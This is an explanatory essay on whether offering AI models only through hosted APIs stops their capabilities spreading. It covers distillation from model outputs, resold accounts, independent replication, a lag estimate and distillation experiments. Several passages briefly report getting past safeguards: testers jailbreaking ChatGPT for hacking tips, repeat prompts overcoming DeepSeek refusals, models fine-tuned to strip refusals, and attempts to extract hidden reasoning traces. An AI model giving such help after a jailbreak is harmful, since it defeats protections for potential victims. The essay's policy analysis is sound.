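# Does API-only release stop AI capabilities from spreading?

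## What API-only release controls and how a capability can still spread

API-only release means offering an AI model through a hosted service while keeping the model private. A customer types into a website or an app, or writes a program that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers return an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all offered this way. Developers have commercial reasons for doing this, but they also say it is safer because they can later restrict a capability that runs only on their servers. Outsiders can get around such restrictions if they train their own model on the answers, use prompts that bypass the hosted model's safeguards, use stolen or resold accounts, or build an equally good model without using the original.

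Safety was one of three reasons OpenAI (2020) gave for offering its GPT-3 family of language models through its first API instead of publishing them. The other two were that the API would help pay for research and that the models were so large that few others could afford to run them. On safety, OpenAI said it could respond to misuse of the API, whereas access to an open-source model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up later. At first, the company let in only approved customers and reviewed each application before launch.

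### Weights, and who holds them

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training, the first and largest stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run and retrain the model without asking the developer.

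Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale by how much their developers share. At the most closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models available only inside a single app, then models behind an API, then models that customers may fine-tune (train a little further for their own purposes) through the API without receiving the weights. All of these count as closed. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that anyone can download. Most of them are not open source in the full sense, because their developers keep the training data and code private.

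*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes a model as information, a file that people can copy and inspect, from a model as a tool that does work. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the file. Releasing only part of a model works badly. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get the whole chatbot working by finding substitute code online.

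### What a developer gives up by publishing

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of its safeguards. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans all run on the developer's side, so a person who downloads the weights gets none of them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is part of the weights, but that person can train the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the number of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Fine-tuning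 on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. A developer that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if users adopt it. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to do so. This permanence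 also has advantages. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no provider can change or retire a model people are using, and that they can run it without sending their data to anyone.

The host's powers are also limited to future requests. A developer that bans an account cannot take back the answers it has already sent. Shevlane observed that someone who publishes software cannot revoke it and that recipients can pass it on, and the same is true of answers. This seldom matters for a single answer, but several million can be used to train another model.

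### Three things "proliferation" can mean

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people its developer did not choose or can no longer stop. It can happen in three ways. In unauthorised use, someone accesses the original model without permission, or gets help from it that the developer forbids, but does not obtain its weights. In copying, someone trains another model to reproduce some of the original's ability and holds the new model's weights. In independent replication, someone builds an equally capable model with their own research and computing power, without needing access to the original.

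The controls available to a developer depend on how the capability spreads. Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may do what with a model, from controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering the model or making their own version to escape the use controls. Use controls address unauthorised use, while reproduction controls can hinder copying, at least while the copier is still collecting the model's answers. Neither affects a rival laboratory that has never been a customer, and the developer can do little about such a laboratory except keep its own methods secret.

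Political debate tends to confuse stealing a model's weights with copying its capabilities from its answers. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill aimed at copying, titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that copiers do not break in and download weights or source code, and that the model remains a black box to them. Lawyers may argue over whether "theft" is still the right word, but he is right about what copiers obtain, and the remedy depends on it. Better server security can stop someone from stealing the weights, but it does not stop a customer from saving the answers.

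### How one model learns from another

This kind of copying is called distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technical version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give 97 per cent to "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The student is trained to match those probabilities, but customers of a hosted model typically see only "Paris". For that reason Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues in his newsletter Interconnects that the technical version is not possible through an API, and that what people now call distillation is mostly using a model to generate training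 data.

Supervised fine-tuning uses such data to train a model further, teaching it to reproduce example answers. The copier asks the teacher questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

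A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It is more useful than the answer alone to someone copying the model, because it contains the method as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* that traces are a prime target for this reason. Many providers hide their models' traces or show only a summary, and copiers try to get the models to reveal the full text.

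Capabilities gained through reinforcement learning are harder to copy. In this training, a model attempts tasks itself, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and receives a reward for success. A strong teacher model can help by grading the attempts, but the student has to generate them, and Lambert notes in Interconnects that this takes most of the computing. If so, the more a leading model's capability comes from reinforcement learning, the less of it others can copy from saved answers alone. The Reuters investigation in AsiaOne likewise concludes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

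Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some open-weight licences allow outsiders to do the same. Unauthorised distillation breaks the provider's terms or access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but the practice is common, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Companies and governments also call unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation", and in September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The Frontier Model Forum brief raises the concern that the student model may acquire the ability without the safeguards.

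### Four routes and their price

A capability can still spread by four routes under API-only release. Two involve unauthorised use of the model, either through a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block, or through somebody else's account or API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The other two are copying and independent replication.

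| Route | What the outsider ends up with | Can the developer take it back? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | A separate model with part of the teacher's ability | No; it can only stop further collection | A few million dollars in answers for a large campaign, plus the computing power to train |
| Jailbreaks | Forbidden answers from the original model | It can repair the gap or ban the user, but not recall answers | Hours or more of expert work |
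| Stolen or resold access | Use of the original model, or of a weaker one sold under its name | Yes, account by account, until the seller opens new ones | As little as a tenth of the official price |
| Independent replication | An equal model with its own weights | No | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |

In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that two Chinese laboratories collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The blogger Simon Willison gives the list price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from December 1, 2026 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that output price, the tokens collected from Claude would cost between $3 million and $8 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it uses Gemini's price instead of Claude's and some of the tokens were presumably input.

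Jailbreaking takes skill more than money. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The effort varies between models. For certain kinds of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert work needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

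Resold access is cheap but unreliable. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes middlemen who forward requests through pools of accounts and sell Claude for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. When Anthropic bans an account, suppliers can replace it within hours. But buyers may not get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three such services, and 45.83 per cent failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's characteristic responses with those of the official version. On a medical exam benchmark, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 per cent, against 83.82 per cent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues concede that the check can't prove a substitution, but some of this apparent spread of capabilities is probably fraud. The middlemen also see every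 request and answer. Qian reports claims among Chinese developers that some middlemen sell these logs as training data, which others could use to copy the model's capabilities, but nobody has verified how common this is.

Someone who stole the model's weights, rather than an API key, would have everything that an open-weight release gives away, and the developer could not revoke any of it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

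The cost of independent replication depends on how much exploratory work a follower can skip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments and other exploratory work. A follower who learns from publications or rumour which ideas work could in theory avoid much of that exploratory spending. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported spending $141 million and $216 million on research and development computing over comparable twelve-month periods. Final training runs took a larger share of the budget at MiniMax (22.6 per cent) than at OpenAI, as this theory predicts, but not clearly at Z.ai (12.3 per cent), and Denain and Wu call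 the evidence inconclusive. Leading developers' spending has meanwhile grown much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

MiniMax is also one of the two laboratories in Lambert's estimate. A company can copy some abilities and develop others itself, and the finished model comes with no record of which were copied.

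The question is which of the three kinds of spread (unauthorised use, copying and independent replication) a developer can control through closed release, and for how long. For unauthorised use, control lasts from a ban or repair until someone finds the next way in. For copying and independent replication, the usual measure is the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026. The lag alone doesn't show whether a capability was copied or independently replicated, so determining the cause requires other evidence.

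## The arguments for and against expecting closed release to work

Shevlane calls controlled release "structured access". The developer lets people use an AI system only through a channel it runs, and designs that channel to prevent harmful use and to stop people from escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system. His argument that this can work has several premises, some much stronger than others.

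Shevlane argues that developers cannot separate good uses from bad ones by choosing what to publish. Selective disclosure works for facts, because a government can reveal one fact and keep another secret. A model's weights are more like a blueprint, and anyone who knows enough to use them well also knows enough to misuse them. He adds that developers are poor at forecasting a technology's effects, so they will sometimes want to change their minds after release. The thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards support both points.

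His next premise is that a host can draw finer distinctions than anyone could build into the model itself. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review. A company could probably get approval for a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, and if it later let the chatbot talk about anything, OpenAI could in theory notice from the prompts. This works only when the host can tell what a user is trying to do. A request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

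The argument depends most on a third premise, that customers cannot rebuild the model from its outputs. Shevlane knew that people could train a new model on a hosted model's outputs, and suggested limiting how many queries each user could make. But a per-user limit does little if one customer can use thousands of accounts. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies through more than 24,000 accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach.

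Finally, closed release works only if nobody else offers the same capability without the controls. Shevlane's own analogy with DNA printing shows why this is difficult. Laboratories that print DNA to order can screen the orders for anything dangerous, but as DNA printers become more common, customers can print at home. Some people therefore want manufacturers to build locks into the machines. An AI developer can screen requests to its own model, but it cannot add controls to a rival's.

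Shevlane also answers critics who say that structured access gives developers too much power. He replies that governments could set the access rules, and that publishing a model gives each user freedom to use it but no say over what others do with it. This is a reasonable answer about who should control access, but it doesn't make that control last longer.

### Capabilities spread even if nobody copies

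Even if no customer ever trained a model on a hosted model's answers, the capability would still spread, because training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this, in simplified notation, as performance = A(H(money)), where H turns money into computing operations and A turns those operations into performance. Better chips improve H and better algorithms improve A. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

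Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. The same money also buys more performance each year, for the biggest spender as well as for everyone else, which is the performance effect. The biggest spender therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender has something better.

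A developer can thus stay ahead indefinitely even as others match each of its capabilities in turn. That may be acceptable to a company that only needs to keep its lead over competitors, but it is a problem for anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker can still do harm with a model that isn't the best available.

The lead does help if stronger models can defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this may hold in cybersecurity, where the leader could use its model to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The lead can also disappear as performance nears its ceiling, because the leader gains little from further progress while everyone else catches up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example,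 have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s.

These arguments don't justify publishing weights, which would immediately let others skip the cost of training. Closed developers can also slow the access effect by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but released almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new algorithms increasingly stay with the leading developers until they leak or others discover them.

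### The least protected provider

In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, OpenAI argued that one developer cannot stop copying by securing its own service, because copiers will turn to whichever provider is least protected. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also told the committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

One argument against expecting closed release to work is that a copier needs a good model to learn from, but not any particular one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describes companies that spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Even a single model can have several sellers. *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*,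 from the think tank Center for a New American Security (2026), explains that Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude and promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer, Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see copying that happens there. The think tank adds that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model, and they don't need an account if the model has open weights.

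But the least protected provider's model must also have the ability the copier wants. If one developer is six months ahead at some skill, a copier who uses another developer's model gets a teacher model that is six months behind. OpenAI's argument is therefore strong for abilities that several developers' models have, but much weaker for an ability that only one developer's model has.

### What a follower with a tenth of the computing power can do

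In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) analyzes whether companies with so much less computing can compete with the leaders. Followers can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models to improve their own. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a follower gets a tenth as much out of its chips as the leader does, and a new algorithm doubles the output of both, the follower still gets a tenth as much.

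The follower could get ahead only by inventing better methods. Having less computing power encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has developed several notable algorithms. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the leaders have more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the advantage here, if either side does.

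Replicating methods can be quick. An algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence, as Toner points out, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build something nearly as good from limited public information. But leaders can learn from followers too, especially those that publish their models. A follower who understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Imitation also doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments, given how small a share final training runs took at MiniMax and Z.ai in Denain and Wu's estimates.

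Using the leader's models gives followers a more one-sided advantage, because a weak model has less to teach a strong one. The follower also uses less of its own computing power, since the leader's computers produce the training data. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, and that the savings are larger for a company that wants only a narrow skill. Followers outside China benefit too. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

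Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers keep up. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that it was unlikely to be the primary reason, and that several other factors were at least as important. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of those companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. The Center for a New American Security puts the cost of such training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data.

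### How long the delay might be

A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. It is only an illustration, and its growth rates are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose that a leader trains a model with some new capability, using r times the computing power that a follower has at that moment. The follower's computing power grows by a factor of c each year. Better methods meanwhile divide the amount needed for that capability by g each year, and distillation divides it once more, by d. After t years the follower has cᵗ/r of the leader's original amount and needs 1/(d × gᵗ) of it. It catches up when (cg)ᵗ = r/d, which gives

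lag in years = ln(r/d) / ln(cg)

Take a tenfold gap (r = 10), and let both yearly factors be three (c = g = 3).

| What distillation saves | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|
| Nothing (d = 1) | 12.6 months |
| Two-thirds of the computing (d = 3) | 6.6 months |
| Four-fifths of the computing (d = 5) | 3.8 months |

On these assumptions, a perfect defence against distillation would give the leader about six more months if d is 3 and about nine more if d is 5. The follower would still catch up after a little over a year. Outspending the follower also gains little time, because each doubling of the leader's spending advantage adds less than four months.

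AISI's measured lag of four to seven months for hacking skills is close to the lower two rows, but that doesn't confirm the values of d. A leader with 3.3 times the follower's computing power would also be 6.6 months ahead without any distillation. The formula depends only on the ratio of r to d, so a large gap in computing power with heavy distillation can produce the same lag as a small gap with none.

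The calculation also assumes that leader and follower share their methods, which is false if the leader keeps its methods secret. If the follower's methods improved only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag without distillation would grow from 12.6 months to about 18. A follower that invented better methods than the leader's would catch up sooner.

Another assumption is that trends stay steady. A breakthrough can suddenly cut the computing power that a capability requires, as happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The gap in computing power can also widen. Epoch AI thought in April that American data centre construction and chip export controls might widen it, and that the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. If the gap grew to thirtyfold, the lag for a follower that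 saved two-thirds of the computing through distillation would return to 12.6 months.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. If a developer keeps its strongest model to itself or sells it only to selected customers, d falls towards 1 unless another provider sells something as good. The developer can also keep selling the model and try to catch the copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. What the copiers learn may fall by less. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. A 90 per cent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, which is more than the R1 distillation used, and a 99 per cent cut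 would have left it with 1 billion, which is less, so where the cut falls in Anthropic's range could matter a great deal.

The real delay would be longer than the formula gives, for two reasons. The formula leaves out the time a follower needs to collect answers and then train on them, and the training alone takes perhaps three months. It also gives the date when a follower could match the leader, but everyone else gets the capability only once the follower publishes its weights, and not all followers do. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed.

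### When delay is worth having

The dispute is therefore mostly about delay. Shevlane's controls apply to the developer's own copy of a capability, and the access effect eventually gives other people their own copies. People who accept both points can still disagree about whether the delay lasts a few months or a few years, and whether it does any good.

Delay is most valuable when people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures depend on the time between when a leading developer discovers a harmful capability and when malicious or irresponsible people get it. A few months could help a lot if defenders use them to fix software. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may in biology, the delay only postpones the harm unless governments use it to set up other barriers, such as screening DNA orders.

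The developer must also know what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become known only after release, when part of the delay has passed. The developer must then tell the people who need to prepare, and Toner cautions against using worries about intellectual property as an excuse not to.

Toner notes that many measures against copying would probably also flag legitimate customers by mistake. Those mistakes may be acceptable for a model that can break into computer networks. But delaying the spread of an ability that is harmless in anyone's hands, such as summarising a meeting, protects the developer's revenue without making anyone safer.

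## Experiments on what a model learns from another model's answers

How long closed release delays a follower depends partly on how much computing the follower saves through distillation. Outsiders can't observe how a leading commercial model is trained, but they can test distillation on a small scale, and researchers have trained well over a thousand small student models to do so. The results changed sharply between 2023 and 2025. Early students learned little from their teachers beyond style, while later ones, which trained on reasoning traces, became much better at mathematics and programming.

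### Matching probabilities and copying text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to compress a large "teacher" network into a "student" that needs less compute to serve to many users. The method uses the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers, which are informative. An image-recognition network may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot. A student that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other, which it can't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

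The teacher computes a score vᵢ for each possible answer i and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 per cent, so the wrong answers hardly affect the student's training. At T = 5 they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature and train the student, whose own probabilities are qᵢ, to make this loss as small as possible:

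loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + w × (−ln q_correct)

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, with both computed at the raised temperature. The second term rewards the student for the correct answer at the normal temperature, and usually worked best with a low weight w. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's effect on training.

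Hinton and colleagues tested a large network and a smaller one on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 test errors, and the smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network (the student) to match the probabilities of the large one (the teacher), it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

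Most hosted language models return only text, so a copier has to train on that. The loss is then

loss = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the teacher's t-th token. At each position, training raises the probability of the one token that the teacher happened to write. This is a noisier version of the same lesson. If the copier could sample answers to the same question endlessly, the average of this loss would equal the cost of matching the teacher's full probabilities at temperature 1. But a single sample shows only one of the tokens the teacher might have written. Hinton and colleagues point out that full probabilities carry much more information per example, so someone who has only text needs more of it.

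*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds public training sets for reasoning models, used AI models to answer questions and also to write them, pick out the hard ones and check the answers. In mathematics, students trained on the best machine-written questions scored 58.8, about the same as the 58.5 for those trained on the best human-written ones. No method of discarding doubtful answers clearly beat keeping them all. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that much of what people call distillation is data cleaning, in which a model uses many tokens to turn existing material into a smaller amount of good training text. When a teacher only grades attempts during reinforcement learning, the student may improve without seeing the teacher's answer.

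### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups trained small models on text from OpenAI's models. Among the best known was Stanford's Alpaca, built on Meta's LLaMA. The developers of another, Vicuna, said it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning three base models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of the output came from conversations that users had posted on the public web, so the researchers could build this dataset without sending OpenAI any requests.

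In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic subjects, the students did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent agreement between two answers from ChatGPT itself. The imitation models had also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, and used it even when their answers were entirely wrong.

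Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these pairs raised the 13-billion-weight model's score on the test from 20 to 27. ChatGPT scored 31, so the training closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. Training on the broad mix of conversations had lowered the same model's score to 15.

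"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, which uses about a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to bring out what it already knows. People often cite the paper as evidence that copying fails. But its argument is also a warning for closed developers, because it implies that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy a product's behaviour. LLaMA was far behind ChatGPT in 2023, whereas today's followers start much closer to the leading models.

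### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes out long reasoning traces in which it tries approaches, checks them and starts again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, announced six smaller models that DeepSeek built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output. The training set had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens each.

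Guha and colleagues and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) both describe training these students by ordinary fine-tuning on text. Epoch AI says the students learned from R1's full probabilities, which appears to be a mistake. The difference matters because a customer who could see a hosted model's full traces could also have fine-tuned a student on them.

The table gives the scores that Epoch AI collected for R1 and four models trained on its answers. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

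| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these students scored within about ten points of R1 on every test, with a twentieth as many weights. The smallest scored 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 per cent as high on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A test of easy problems can therefore make a small student look almost as good as the model it learned from.

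Small differences in the table mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs of the 14B student on AIME, with scores from 56.7 to 80 per cent and an average of 70. The gap between the 14B and 32B students on AIME is well within that range, while the fall to the 1.5B student is far outside it. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Guha and colleagues measured the 7B student at 33 per cent on GPQA, 16 points below the score in the table.

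DeepSeek also compared small models trained on R1's traces with small models put through the same kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the models trained on the traces did better. A developer of small models therefore gained more from a good teacher's traces than from the teacher's training method.

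The most systematic evidence comes from Guha and colleagues, who ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one step in building the dataset, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them and tested the result on mathematics, programming and science. They then combined the best choices to build a set of 1.2 million examples. The student trained on this set, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, against 38 per cent for DeepSeek's own student of the same size.

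In these experiments, unlike those of 2023, training on more copied data made the students more capable. The project's first 7B model trained on 17,000 examples and scored 14.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Its successors scored 29.3 per cent with 114,000 examples, 60.7 per cent with about a million and 69 per cent with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between versions, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole rise. But scores still climbed when Guha and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and increased the data from 316 examples to 31,600.

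The base models were better than those in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, and the datasets were larger, concentrated on a few subjects, and included the working as well as the answers. No experiment cleanly separates the effects of these changes. The new results fit the older finding that narrow copying works, since mathematics and programming are narrow compared with everything ChatGPT can do. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that ranges across academic subjects, OpenThinker3-7B did no better than DeepSeek's student, scoring 10.2 per cent against 12.4 per cent.

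### How much computing copying saves

Epoch AI used the R1 students to estimate how much computing a developer saves by training on another model's answers. Without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much computing for pre-training to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. Epoch AI finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious, and looked for cases that cover a wider range of abilities.

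Epoch AI found two examples of distillation in broadly capable models, but neither gives a clean measure of the saving. The first is Olmo 3, a fully open model that Lambert helped to build, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The second is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its larger ones. They probably have several times fewer weights than their teachers, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that depend on remembering facts. The first example shows a saving in training data and the second a saving in weights, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch AI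 acknowledges that its estimate of a several-fold saving for a broadly capable model is therefore a judgement from patchy evidence.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (May 2026) supports the same conclusion with a direct measurement. It describes three small models that learned from an 8-billion-weight model in the same open family. They trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for their teacher, and took between a half and a tenth as much computing as similar small models from other developers. Their results on multilingual tests were competitive. However, the developers had the teacher's weights, so the paper is a better guide to how much computing a company can save by distilling its own models than to how much a customer can save through an API.

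Copying a model takes compute to generate the teacher's answers and to train the student on them. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) treats generation as much the larger part, which is true when the student is far smaller than the teacher. A rough calculation for R1 shows that both can take little compute compared with training the teacher. A model needs about two operations per active weight to generate a token and about six per weight to train on one. Generating R1's 4 billion tokens therefore took around 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and one pass of training the 32B student on them took around 8 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴, nearly four thousand times as much as the two together.

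That comparison makes copying look better than it is, because the students were already capable models. Alibaba had paid to pre-train Qwen before DeepSeek fine-tuned it. The students cheaply gained a way of reasoning to add to knowledge they already had. A follower without a good base model would have to build or download one. Downloading is usually possible, because many good base models now have open weights.

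### Small students and unexpected teachers

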